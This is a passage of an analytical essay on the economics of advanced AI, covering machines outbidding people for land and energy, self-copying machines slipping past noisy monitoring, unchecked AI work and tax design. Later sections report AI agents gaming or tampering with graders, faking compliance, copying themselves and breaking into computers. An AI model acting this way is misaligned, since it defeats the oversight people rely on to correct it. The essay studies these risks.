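Output rises with each row of the table while the number of people falls, so an economist who tracked only output would conclude that the economy was improving. By the third row, people have lost everything they gained from having machines, although they still own more than half the land.

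People lose little at first. When they go from owning all the land to owning 80 per cent of it, their number falls by only 6 per cent, although the number of machines nearly doubles. The extra machines raise total rent from 1 to 1.25, so people's 80 per cent share is still worth 1 unit, and they lose only through lower wages. If AI systems acquired land gradually, landowners would see little warning in their own incomes.

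How machines would first get land is less clear, because at the human maximum they have nothing left to save. Korinek suggests that people might give AI systems an initial endowment, or that AI systems might accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient than people. A very capable AI might also collect an agency rent, which is extra income an agent can keep because the person it works for can't fully check what it does. Human managers already collect such rents, and Korinek sees the growing savings of technology companies in the 2010s as an early sign that machines do too. This is weak evidence, since a company may also save for tax reasons or because its shareholders trust it to invest. Korinek also allows for AI that takes resources outside the market, by manipulation or force.

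### An economy of machines alone

In the bottom row of the table, 4 machines produce 4 units and absorb all of them. Each machine receives 0.5 units for its work and 0.5 in rent. The abstract of Korinek's paper in *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, NBER's programme for a 2018 conference, presents an economy where machines absorb all the output as the limiting case of the framework. Korinek takes this case to refute the belief, defended by other economists, that an economy needs human demand.

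Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) illustrates how such an economy could work with a loop between two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each sells to the other. If 10 robots mine enough for 12 tonnes of steel before they wear out, and each new robot takes 1 tonne, the next round will have 12 robots, and the loop can grow until ore runs short. The post argues that such loops are unlikely to form often, because the first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. Such a loop would therefore have to arise by accident.

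Korinek's result is compatible with that doubt, because it concerns whether a machine-only economy could keep going once it existed. The result also depends on a production function in which machines can do everything people do. In the small economy that makes 100 units, output depends on K^0.3 · L^0.6 · T^0.1, where L is human work, so output without people is zero however many machines there are. A machine-only economy is possible only if machines can also mine the ore, make the chips and repair one another.

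For machines to absorb the rent, it must also be spent on them. Suppose an AI that owned all the land spent its rent on paperclips, Bostrom's standard example of a pointless goal, and the machines had only their earnings for upkeep. Their number would settle at 1 instead of 4. Output would be 2 units, with 1 going to upkeep and 1 to paperclips. The paperclips maintain neither people nor machines, so the market-clearing equation would need a third term for them. The AI entity in Korinek and Lockwood's tax model also spends in this way, and it reinvests what is left after tax.

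### Whether it matters that machines enjoy nothing

A critic may object that a machine using electricity is not consuming, because the UN Statistics Division defines consumption as use for the "direct satisfaction" of needs or wants. By this definition, a server farm that serves no one is wasting resources. The blog post on mining robots similarly calls an economy that has lost all contact with human purposes "utterly pointless".

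Korinek notes that absorbing resources requires neither consciousness nor a soul. Electricity used by a server is unavailable to a household whether or not the server feels anything. A seller of land or power looks at the bid, and a buyer needs money and some rule for spending it to make one. An investment fund run by a simple program already has both.

Korinek and Lockwood's model uses the same formula for human and AI preferences, with different discount factors. The representative human values a stream of consumption as the sum of β^t · ln(consumption), where t counts the years. The AI entity values spending on its own goals as the sum of γ^t · ln(spending). It therefore spends a share 1 − γ of gross output on those goals each year, which is 4 per cent if γ = 0.96 and 1 per cent if γ = 0.99. A more patient AI leaves more for investment and taxes. People's consumption depends on γ, but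 not on whether the AI enjoys its spending. The model distinguishes between human and AI only in the welfare function, which includes only the human's sum.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar separation but is more pessimistic about the machines. In its model, companies deploy AI systems whose work people cannot afford to check. Some of these systems pursue measurable targets in ways that help no one, and their resource use crowds out both human consumption and investment. The paper calls the result "counterfeit utility", which is a judgement about value. Even if a reader rejects that judgement, the systems' resource use still leaves less for people.

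Enjoyment matters when deciding which allocation is better. Before trading begins, Perrier classifies every entity as a tool, a delegate, a self-directed agent whose welfare counts, or a being whose welfare counts because it may be conscious. An AI does not acquire welfare merely by acting autonomously, so a powerful trader can still be a tool when welfare is compared. This classification can reverse a judgment about efficiency. In the economy with 1 person, 2 machines and 3 units of output, moving half a unit from the machines to the person benefits the person this year and harms nobody if the machines are tools, but it harms both machines if their welfare counts.

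The best point on the absorption frontier depends on how much value an observer gives to machines. Suppose an observer values each person at 1 and each machine at some weight ω, and wants the highest total with Am = 4. At ω = 0 the observer chooses the human maximum, with 4/3 people and 2/3 of a machine. At ω = 0.4 the best choice is 1 person and 2 machines. From ω = 4/7 upwards, the best choice has no people in it. Someone who thought a machine's existence worth only 60 per cent of a person's would therefore prefer the machine-only economy if they judged economies by adding up these values. Many people will take this as a reason to reject adding up, or to insist that existing people have claims that possible machines lack. The observers disagree about ethics but agree on the figures in the table.

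Replacing the machines with enhanced humans, who each do 4 units of work and absorb 1, leaves the frontier unchanged. At one end of it, 4 enhanced people live on land where no ordinary people remain. The enhanced people presumably enjoy their lives, so the charge of pointlessness no longer applies, but the ordinary people have still disappeared for the same economic reason.

Enjoyment could still affect the allocation in one way. Owners and voters decide who may hold land, and their decisions may depend on whether they believe, rightly or wrongly, that machines have feelings. People who thought AI systems could suffer might grant them property, which would move the economy down the table. People who were sure that AI systems felt nothing would find it easier to bar them from owning anything.

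## The prediction that machines will outbid people for land and energy

In Korinek's example economy, people lose out if machines come to own the land. Korinek and Stiglitz explain why that might happen without theft or a change in the law. They expect machines to keep getting better at producing goods and cheaper to multiply, while people change little, so machines could outbid people for whatever is in fixed supply. They call this a Malthusian race. It begins only if people do not, or cannot, assert ownership of AI systems, so that the systems earn and spend money for themselves.

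### The Malthusian race

People and machines each depend on a production technology, which turns their work into goods, and a reproduction technology, which turns goods into more people or more machines. AI is gaining on people in production. The gap is wider in reproduction, because human biology barely changes, while computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years. At that pace, the money that builds one machine today will build 32 equally powerful ones in ten years.

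At first the machines compete with people for few resources. They need silicon, which households have no use for, and they pay well for programmers and intellectual property. People without useful skills lose income, but humanity as a whole gains from trading with such productive partners, and the change looks like ordinary productivity growth. As machines multiply, they begin to compete for land and energy, and the prices of both rise. Eventually people whose incomes have not kept up must reduce their consumption so much that their population falls.

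A small example shows how late the warning could come. Suppose a person has an income of 1 unit, owns no land, and needs a tenth of a plot to grow their food. Farmers pay 1 unit a year to rent a plot. AI systems could use the same plots for solar panels and data centres, and the rent they can afford starts at 0.1 units and doubles every two years.

| Year | Highest machine bid per plot | Rent per plot | Share of the person's income needed for food land |
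|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 12 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 64% |
| 14 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 128% |

For more than six years, the machines can't outbid a farmer, and rents do not change. Less than seven years later, the land needed to grow a person's food costs that person's entire income. This assumes that the machines' bids keep doubling, which probably overstates their growth. A machine's bid depends on the price of its output, and if that price falls as fast as the machines improve, the bids will not rise.

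Rents need not rise in the early stage either, while people are still the only buyers. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that is also used to make the automated good. If people care equally about land and the basic resource, total rent equals the amount of the resource left over after production. With 100 units of the resource, of which 40 go into the automated good, rent is 60. Suppose automation then halves the amount of the resource needed to make each unit of the good. If people buy 50% more of the good, production uses 30 units and rent rises to 70. If they buy three times as much, production uses 60 units and rent falls to 40. So automation raises rents only when people spend less in total on the automated good. However, AI buys nothing in this model, and machines that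 spent their own income on land would add to the demand for it.

Korinek and Stiglitz think the population decline in the last stage could happen without anyone starving. They accept the objection that people in rich countries choose how many children to have, and that food has little to do with the choice. The population would still shrink if more and more people concluded from prices that they couldn't give two children the space, education and prospects they want for them. The subsistence requirement then becomes the income at which people choose to have enough children to replace themselves, which may be far more than they need to stay alive. If couples average 1.4 children, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations fewer than 2 per cent of the original number remain.

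Choice could also stop the decline, but only if people as a group keep their land. Each person would then have more land as the population falls, and children would become affordable again.

### How far the limits could recede

Malthus expected land to limit population, but in rich countries it no longer does. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that AI might lift each new constraint. They estimate that people use about 0.1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and more is available beyond Earth. The share is nearer 0.01 per cent, since Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and people use about 20.

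The time this gains depends on how fast demand grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes a simulation that assumes energy demand grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 15 per cent with it. A thousandfold increase takes about 350 years at 2 per cent but only about 50 at 15 per cent. If a ten-thousandfold increase is available, growth at 15 per cent can continue for roughly another 16 years.

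Expanding into space would postpone the competition for resources, perhaps by centuries, but would end it only if the machines stopped multiplying so fast. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, it would grow at most eightfold, while a population growing by 1 per cent a year would multiply more than 20,000 times.

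### Korinek's proposition and its three exceptions

Korinek stated the prediction formally in January 2018, for an economy with any number of goods. If machine productivity keeps growing, both the human population and the marginal product of human work tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. Korinek named the result the "Law of Iron Population", after the iron law of population associated with Malthus.

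People avoid being outbid if they retain all ownership, which keeps the economy at the human maximum of the absorption frontier. Better machines then let the land sustain more people, as in Korinek's example economy, but they still lower wages.

This condition is stricter than the example requires. Suppose people own only half the land but never lose any of it. Their population settles at 0.93 when a machine does 4 units of work, at 3.9 when it does 20 and at 18.9 when it does 100, because their rent grows with output. For people to disappear, their share of the land has to keep shrinking. That could happen once AI systems own some land, save the rent and buy more. If people sold 2 per cent of their remaining land each year, they would have 13 per cent of their original land left after a century.

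People are also safe if AI has no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human goods. In the rent example, machines would then never bid for farmland, so its rent would stay at 1 however rich they became. Data centres in deserts or in orbit would come close to meeting this condition. Energy is the difficult case, because farms, homes and computers all need it.

The remaining exception is an economy in which AI depends on something that can't be provided without human labour. Adding machines then increases demand for human work, which keeps wages up, and if machines bid up prices until people couldn't afford to live, they would lose the labour they depend on. The number of people this protects depends on how much human work the machines require. If one technician can maintain a thousand machines, a billion machines require only a million technicians.

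*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result without markets. In its model, AI systems that share software and hardware can all fail at once, and people may restore them. If AI can't restore itself, it recovers less well as the human population shrinks, so it becomes scarcer and does less harm. AI can therefore drive the number of people to zero only if it can restore itself. The paper also finds that natural selection favours AI systems that invest in their own recovery, once such investment is productive enough. Markets provide a similar incentive, since the more AI systems pay for essential human work, the more an inventor can earn by replacing it. This makes the labour exception the least dependable of the three over a long period.

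### Earlier models of machine populations

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived falling wages and a machine population explosion from a standard growth model. Output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with diminishing returns to all of them together, as there would be if something else were in fixed supply. While computers are expensive they do only a few jobs. They make the people in all the other jobs more valuable, and wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do human work, investors build machine workers until

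wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

Suppose a machine worker costs 100 units, interest is 5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. The formula uses the continuous rate of decline, about 35 per cent a year, which lowers prices by about 29 per cent over each year. The machine must earn about 40 units a year to be worth building. Two years later it costs 50 units and must earn only about 20 a year, and a person who does the same work can't charge more than that.

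With Hanson's numbers, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines take over human jobs and by 45 per cent afterwards, which doubles output every 18 months. The number of machine workers more than doubles every year, faster than output, so output per worker falls. Wages might drop below what a person needs to live. Yet people who keep a constant fraction of all capital see their income grow as fast as the economy. Wages can recover if customers insist on being served by a human. If these services remain 5 per cent of output, human wages rise with output, which then doubles every 27 months.

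Bostrom's concern is how digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated human brains, would multiply. *Superintelligence 17* summarises his argument that if each new mind receives resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because the minds most inclined to copy themselves will come to outnumber the rest. Requiring minds that copy themselves to provide for their copies avoids this. The next instalment, *Superintelligence 18*, quotes Bostrom's description of people in such a world as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". It considers this unlikely, since people with some capital would do well unless they lost much of it to theft or trickery, or multiplied greatly themselves. Hanson reaches the same conclusion, which again makes people's fate depend on whether they keep what they own.

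A universal basic income is a common pool of the kind Bostrom describes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that it would quickly run out if digital minds had an equal claim to it. Suppose a government divides 1,000 units a year equally among 100 people, so that each receives 10 units and needs 1 to live. A single digital mind then qualifies and copies itself, and the number of digital minds doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 of them, and each recipient's share has fallen to 0.89 units a year. People can no longer live on that share, but digital minds that need only a hundredth of a unit each can go on copying themselves.

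Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction, such as quotas or a required deposit large enough to support each new mind. They argue that people would accept similar rules for themselves if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes.

They also propose a division of resources that both sides might accept, with 99.99 per cent for digital minds and 0.01 per cent for people. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent would equal everything the world now produces. The share would have to come from that larger economy, because 0.01 per cent of Earth's land is less than two square metres per person.

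### Land that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could halt AI research in time. They argue that progress might have to stop well short of general intelligence, and that a graduate student working in a garage might still build the first superhuman system. That scenario is hard to reconcile with the cost of training leading AI models. They look instead for ways people could live alongside machines richer than themselves.

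Korinek and Stiglitz's main proposal is to forbid people by law to transfer the land they already own, so that they could keep using it whatever its price. In the rent example, the landless person is ruined by year 14, but a neighbour who owns a tenth of a plot eats as well as before. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation" in an economy that AI dominates.

The ban is necessary because selling would often make sense to individual owners. Machines may be more patient than people. Korinek and Lockwood's tax model uses discount factors of 0.96 for a person and 0.99 for a patient AI. With those factors, a plot that yields 1 unit of rent a year forever is worth 24 units to the person and 99 to the AI, so each would gain, by their own valuation, from a sale at any price in between. AI may also earn more from the land, and if it earned twice as much, it could pay up to 198. A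 seller who invested the proceeds could still leave something to the next generation. But if patient AI savers had pushed returns down to about 1 per cent, a person with a discount factor of 0.96 would prefer to spend the money.

A ban on sales would also have to cover very long leases and loans secured on the land, since both can hand over its use for generations. Renting the land out for a year at a time would do less harm, because the owner could soon take it back.

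Energy needs a different rule because people use it up. A household that owned a tank of fuel would eventually empty it, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest permanent rights to a flow. Such a right might give each person 2.5 kilowatts, about the current world average.

The alternative is to pay people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. In the rent example, a payment of 0.1 units covers a person's food land at the start. By year 12 the payment would have to be 0.64, and one fixed at 0.1 would rent only about a sixth of the land needed. Linking the payment to average consumer prices would not be enough, because the average would include software and other goods that keep getting cheaper. Korinek notes in the September 2018 slides that technology can reduce the income people need for subsistence. For example, if farmers learned to grow the same food on half the land, the payment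 for land could be half as large. He also lists steering technological progress as an option.

An indexed income lets people live where they like and doesn't require reserving particular plots for them, but someone has to keep paying it, whereas land feeds its owner directly. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, every version depends on superintelligent AI not using its powers to override the property rights.

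## The view that markets can divert output to machines without anyone intending it

In Korinek's example economy, people are safe as long as they own the land. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all of the fixed factor and every firm, and can unplug any machine, yet still end up with nothing to consume. No AI in this economy owns or tries to acquire anything. Small errors in software make some machines copy themselves slightly too often, and ordinary buying and selling does not stop the copies from spreading.

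### Machines that make machines

Each round, firms combine hardware (H) and electricity (E) to produce output F(H,E), which can be consumption goods or new hardware. Hardware lasts one round. The electricity supply is fixed at 1 unit per round. If the amount of hardware stays constant, people can consume F(H,1) − H each round.

Take F(H,E) = 4HE/(H+E). With all the electricity in use, the economy can sustain any of these outcomes:

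| Hardware | Output | Replacing hardware | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The best plan for people uses 1 unit of hardware and yields 1 unit of consumption. The bottom row is the counterpart of the earlier economy with 2,250 machines, which produced a great deal and left people nothing. (The formula relaxes one technical condition in the paper, that the first tiny amount of any input is infinitely productive, but none of the steps below needs it.)

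In the standard model, a firm's owner decides how much of the firm's output becomes new machines. In Ely and Szentes's model, each machine's software determines this split, using a single number, h. The machine puts the first h units of its output into copies of itself and any remainder into consumption goods. With enough electricity to produce 2 units, a machine with h = 1 makes 1 copy and 1 unit of consumption goods, while a machine with h = 1.5 makes 1.5 copies and half a unit of consumption goods. Each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes. People decide only how much electricity a machine gets.

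A competitive (or Walrasian) equilibrium is a set of prices at which firms maximise profit, every market clears, and free entry leaves firms with no profit. In the efficient equilibrium of the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity, then sells one new machine and 1 unit of consumption goods for a total of 2. People earn 1 by selling their electricity and spend it on the consumption goods.

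Ely and Szentes borrow a test from evolutionary biology to find out whether an equilibrium would last. They imagine machines with different software, too few to affect prices. Normal machines replace themselves one for one, and the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if none of these variants can multiply faster than that.

### When buyers can read the software

Machines with different software can sell at different prices if buyers can tell them apart. Suppose nobody will pay for a machine that makes more than one copy of itself. A firm that has a machine with h = 1.5 could spend 1 on electricity and get 1.5 worthless machines and half a unit of consumption goods. It would lose 0.5 and could not profit by using less electricity, so it would leave the machine off and the variant would die out. Ely and Szentes use prices like these to prove that the efficient equilibrium can be stable.

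But the low price is self-fulfilling. If everyone expected the copies to sell for 1, the same firm could buy the machine for 1, power it for 1, and sell its output for 2. It would break even like any other firm and have no reason to leave the machine off, so the variant would spread. Transparency allows prices to keep self-copying machines from spreading, but doesn't guarantee it.

### When buyers cannot read the software

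If software is opaque, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity. A variant with h = 1.01 makes 1.01 copies and 0.99 units of consumption goods. Its owner breaks even and notices nothing. After 100 rounds, the variant has grown about 2.7-fold relative to its rivals (1.01^100 ≈ 2.7), so the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

The only other equilibrium, with 3 units of hardware and no consumption, is stable. Each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity, produces 1 unit of output, and uses all of it to make one copy. A variant that set aside a tenth of its output for people would make only 0.9 copies, and its numbers would fall by 88 per cent after 20 rounds. No variant can make more than one copy, because there isn't enough electricity.

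People still own all the electricity, but it earns them nothing. A firm that buys one machine and makes one machine has no money left for power, so the price of electricity must be zero. In Korinek's economy, by contrast, landowners collect rent in goods they can consume, and owning the fixed factor protects them.

The zero price depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that people supply all their electricity at any price. If households could use it to heat their homes, they would stop selling before the price reached zero. They would lose all their gains from the machine economy but keep whatever the electricity was worth to them without machines.

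Ely and Szentes compare the two equilibria without tracing how an economy would move from one to the other. They note that letting firms throw machines away free of charge would not change the analysis in any important way. The example shows why. Suppose firms power only as many machines as it pays them to power and scrap the rest at random. Machines that copy themselves more still make up a growing share of the survivors, so the typical h creeps upwards. For a given h, people can consume at most (2 − √h)²:

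| Copies per machine (h) | Hardware in use | New machines scrapped | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 67% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

No machine can produce more than 4 units, however much electricity it gets. Once every machine puts its first 4 units into copies, nothing is left for people, and firms have no reason to switch any machine on.

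### When monitoring is slightly noisy

Real buyers would know something about how a machine had performed. In Ely and Szentes's third case, everyone sees a reading of how many copies a machine made, plus a random error between −a and a. Normal machines make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. A reading above 1 + a exposes a variant, and the worst that can then happen to it is that people destroy all its copies. A reading inside the normal range proves nothing, and the copies sell at the normal price. In each round, the variant's numbers therefore grow by a factor of at least

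h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The formula multiplies the number of copies by the chance of escaping detection. Whether a little more copying pays depends on its slope:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, which measures how common errors of each size are. The first term is the gain from extra copying, and the second is the loss from a higher risk of detection. When h is barely above 1, only an error close to the maximum can expose the variant, and errors that large almost never happen. The first term is then close to 1 and the second close to 0, so extra copying brings a net gain.

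Suppose errors are most often near zero and become steadily rarer towards −0.1 and 0.1. Different variants would then do as follows:

| Copies per machine (h) | Chance of detection | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

The market eliminates the variants that copy themselves most but misses those that copy themselves only slightly too often. Halving the excess copying halves a variant's advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter. However accurate the readings are, some variant is close enough to normal to escape detection. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any noise in the readings, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines produce only machines.

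Their theorem does not cover speed, which matters a great deal in practice. With the readings in the table, the fastest variant takes about 140 rounds to double its numbers. If the readings were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. That is no practical threat if a round lasts a year, but if machines could copy themselves every hour, doubling would take about 19 months.

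The theorem also depends on errors becoming vanishingly rare towards the edge of their range. If errors of every size between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the variant with h = 1.01 would face a 5 per cent risk of detection, and its numbers would shrink by 4 per cent a round. A market that shut down every machine it caught would then stop all variants from spreading. Most measurement errors do become rare near their extremes, so the assumption is reasonable, but the result does not hold for every kind of imperfect monitoring.

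### AI work that nobody checks

Ely and Szentes take opacity as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, opacity results partly from firms' choices. Checking AI takes scarce human time, so a firm skips a check that costs more than the damage the firm expects to bear. Suppose a check costs 10 and would prevent 30 of expected damage, of which 5 would fall on the firm. The firm saves 5 by skipping the check, but society loses 20.

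The paper calls the resources lost to misdirected AI work a leak:

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × AI work deployed

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI follows what people intend. The leak slows the growth of capital:

capital growth = output − human consumption − leak − depreciation

With output of 100, consumption of 70 and depreciation of 20, capital grows by 10 a year if no output is diverted. Suppose firms deploy 50 units of AI work, check 40 per cent of it, and alignment is 0.5. The leak is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 15, so capital shrinks by 5 a year instead. Official output would still be 100 because it includes the misdirected work. People could stop the loss of capital by consuming 65 instead of 70, or by checking 60 per cent of the AI's work, which would cut the leak to 10.

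The systems in this model do not need to copy themselves. Better checking always reduces the leak, but the danger is that AI work will grow faster than people's ability to check it. If deployment doubled to 100 units and firms still checked 40 per cent, the leak would be 30. Firms could have one AI check another cheaply, but systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors, so the leak could rise even as a larger share of work counted as checked.

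The size of these effects is uncertain because the equation assumes that each unit of misdirected AI work uses up one unit of output. The paper's precedents include Zillow's house-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued houses. Zillow bore much of the loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to stop. The case therefore better illustrates a diversion of output that markets correct than one that they allow to continue.

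### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether a market can change the behaviour of AI agents that know nothing about its incentives. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. The agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer to an arithmetic problem, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with the rewritten version.

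In one version of the market, agents paid 1 unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. Over 25 rounds, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". The model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so selecting for short answers reduced accuracy. In another version, tokens were free, but agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 94 per cent.

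Rewriting alone doesn't explain the collapse. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the change was not statistically significant. In eight of the ten markets that charged for tokens, the final population all descended from a single original agent.

The experiment supports one part of Ely and Szentes's argument, that selection can push behaviour in a direction that no agent chose and no customer wanted. This can happen within 25 rounds. However, the experimenters' program did all the copying, and the customers paid even for wrong answers. When mistakes cost money, the same process produced accurate agents.

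### Breaking the chain of copies

In Ely and Szentes's model, a variant spreads only because every machine passes on its own software. Machines in ordinary factories don't do this. A chip plant, for example, makes blank chips, and the buyer chooses what to run on them. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots and, closer to the present, AI systems that help train other AI systems.

Even where machines pass on their software, people could interrupt the process. In the earlier case with noisy readings, the fastest variant grew by 0.5 per cent a round. If owners reinstalled a trusted copy of the software on a random 1 per cent of machines each round, that variant's numbers would shrink, since 1.005 × 0.99 ≈ 0.995. Monitoring would deal with the large errors and reinstallation with the small ones. Reinstallation requires a trusted copy and machines that cannot block it.

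Someone also has to reinstall the software. An owner whose machine copies itself too often still breaks even, so no single firm gains by reinstalling, although everyone gains if most firms do. Lo and Zhao find the same problem in their model of human and AI populations, where judging which AI systems help people takes effort and those who skip it still get most of the benefits. If the benefits are shared equally, those who make the effort eventually die out. A government could require regular reinstallation, as many already require safety inspections for cars, but Ely and Szentes's model contains no audits or bans, so it shows only the limits of prices on their own.

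### Who controls reproduction

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Ely and Szentes distinguish their model from this argument because their machines compete only with other machines.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that competition need not favour selfishness if people do the selecting. Developers and customers can select obedient AI, much as breeders selected docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be a grave danger if it reproduced without human supervision.

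Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and those that spread best survive. Ely and Szentes's economy has features of both, since people decide which machines to power but can't see exactly what they are breeding.

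The dispute is mainly about whether breeders can stay in control. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three scientists warn that any imperfect control selects most strongly for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Dogs became easier to control as people bred them, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which makes it better at deception. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders selected dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

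Lo and Zhao's model suggests that imperfect control can work within limits. People cut the growth of any system they judge to be serving itself. A system can carry on regardless, comply and lose 10 per cent of its growth, fake compliance and lose 15 per cent, or copy itself beyond human control and lose 20 per cent. If people misjudge one system in ten, real compliance spreads fastest when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Systems that carry on regardless do better if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty takes so much growth from compliant systems judged wrongly that faking compliance becomes the better strategy.

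In the same formula, reducing misjudgements to one in twenty removes the upper limit. If faking compliance became easier than complying, no penalty would work. The warning about imperfect control is therefore too broad, but it holds for systems that can easily deceive their evaluators.

Some evidence suggests that evasion is already possible. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boudry would not call this deception in the biological sense, because a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is a fair point about motives but offers less reassurance, because if developers keep and copy the systems that score well, successful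 cheating does affect what they copy.

Penalties also work only while people can enforce them. Once people can't, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours systems that always help people, provided the rewards make up for the growth lost by helping. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and people reward 80 per cent of helpful systems but also, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others. Helping then raises the chance of a reward by 60 percentage points, so a reward worth at least 17 per cent of normal growth is enough. Smaller rewards can be enough if systems often break down and can't easily repair themselves, and people repair mainly the helpful ones. If people rewarded and repaired both groups equally often, selection would favour not helping, however large the reward.

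Software is also becoming more capable of uncontrolled copying. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that pays ordinary hosting companies in Bitcoin for servers and runs a new copy of itself on each one, a small working example of software bidding for hardware. For such programs to evolve by selection, their copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how fast they spread.

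In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classifies the evolutionary methods now used in AI development as breeding, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He also notes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, but that comparison is reassuring only as long as AI depends on people the way parasites depend on their hosts.

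The two sides agree on the most important rule, although Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to go further and put all AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One candidate is the average number of working copies that each system leaves behind before people shut it down. If that number is above 1, the population grows, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person.

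## The view that law and taxes can divide output between people and autonomous AI

In Ely and Szentes's model, prices are the only check on machines. Korinek and Lockwood add a government and work out which taxes would serve people best as AI takes over production. They expect two stages. In the first, the post-labour economy, wages shrink but people are still the consumers, so the government should tax consumption. In the second, autonomous AI absorbs a growing share of output that no consumption tax can reach, so the government has to tax the AI's capital.

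### Taxing consumption as wages shrink

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing labour income. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax could raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the government could raise at most 46 per cent of output, by taxing wages at 77 per cent. If the labour share were 5 per cent, it could raise at most 4.9 per cent of output, even by taxing wages at 98 per cent.

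Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the normal return to capital as a replacement while people own the capital, because people would save less and the economy would end up with fewer machines. A consumption tax at a constant rate avoids this because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. It works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 per cent consumption tax takes 25 of every 125 units a household spends, the same as a 20 per cent tax on its wages and initial wealth.

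Once wages have vanished, only the levy on wealth is left, and it can make consumption almost equal. Suppose one household's capital can pay for 90 units of lifetime consumption and another's for 10, and the government divides the revenue equally between them:

| Consumption tax | Rich household consumes | Poor household consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 |
| 25% | 82 | 18 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 |
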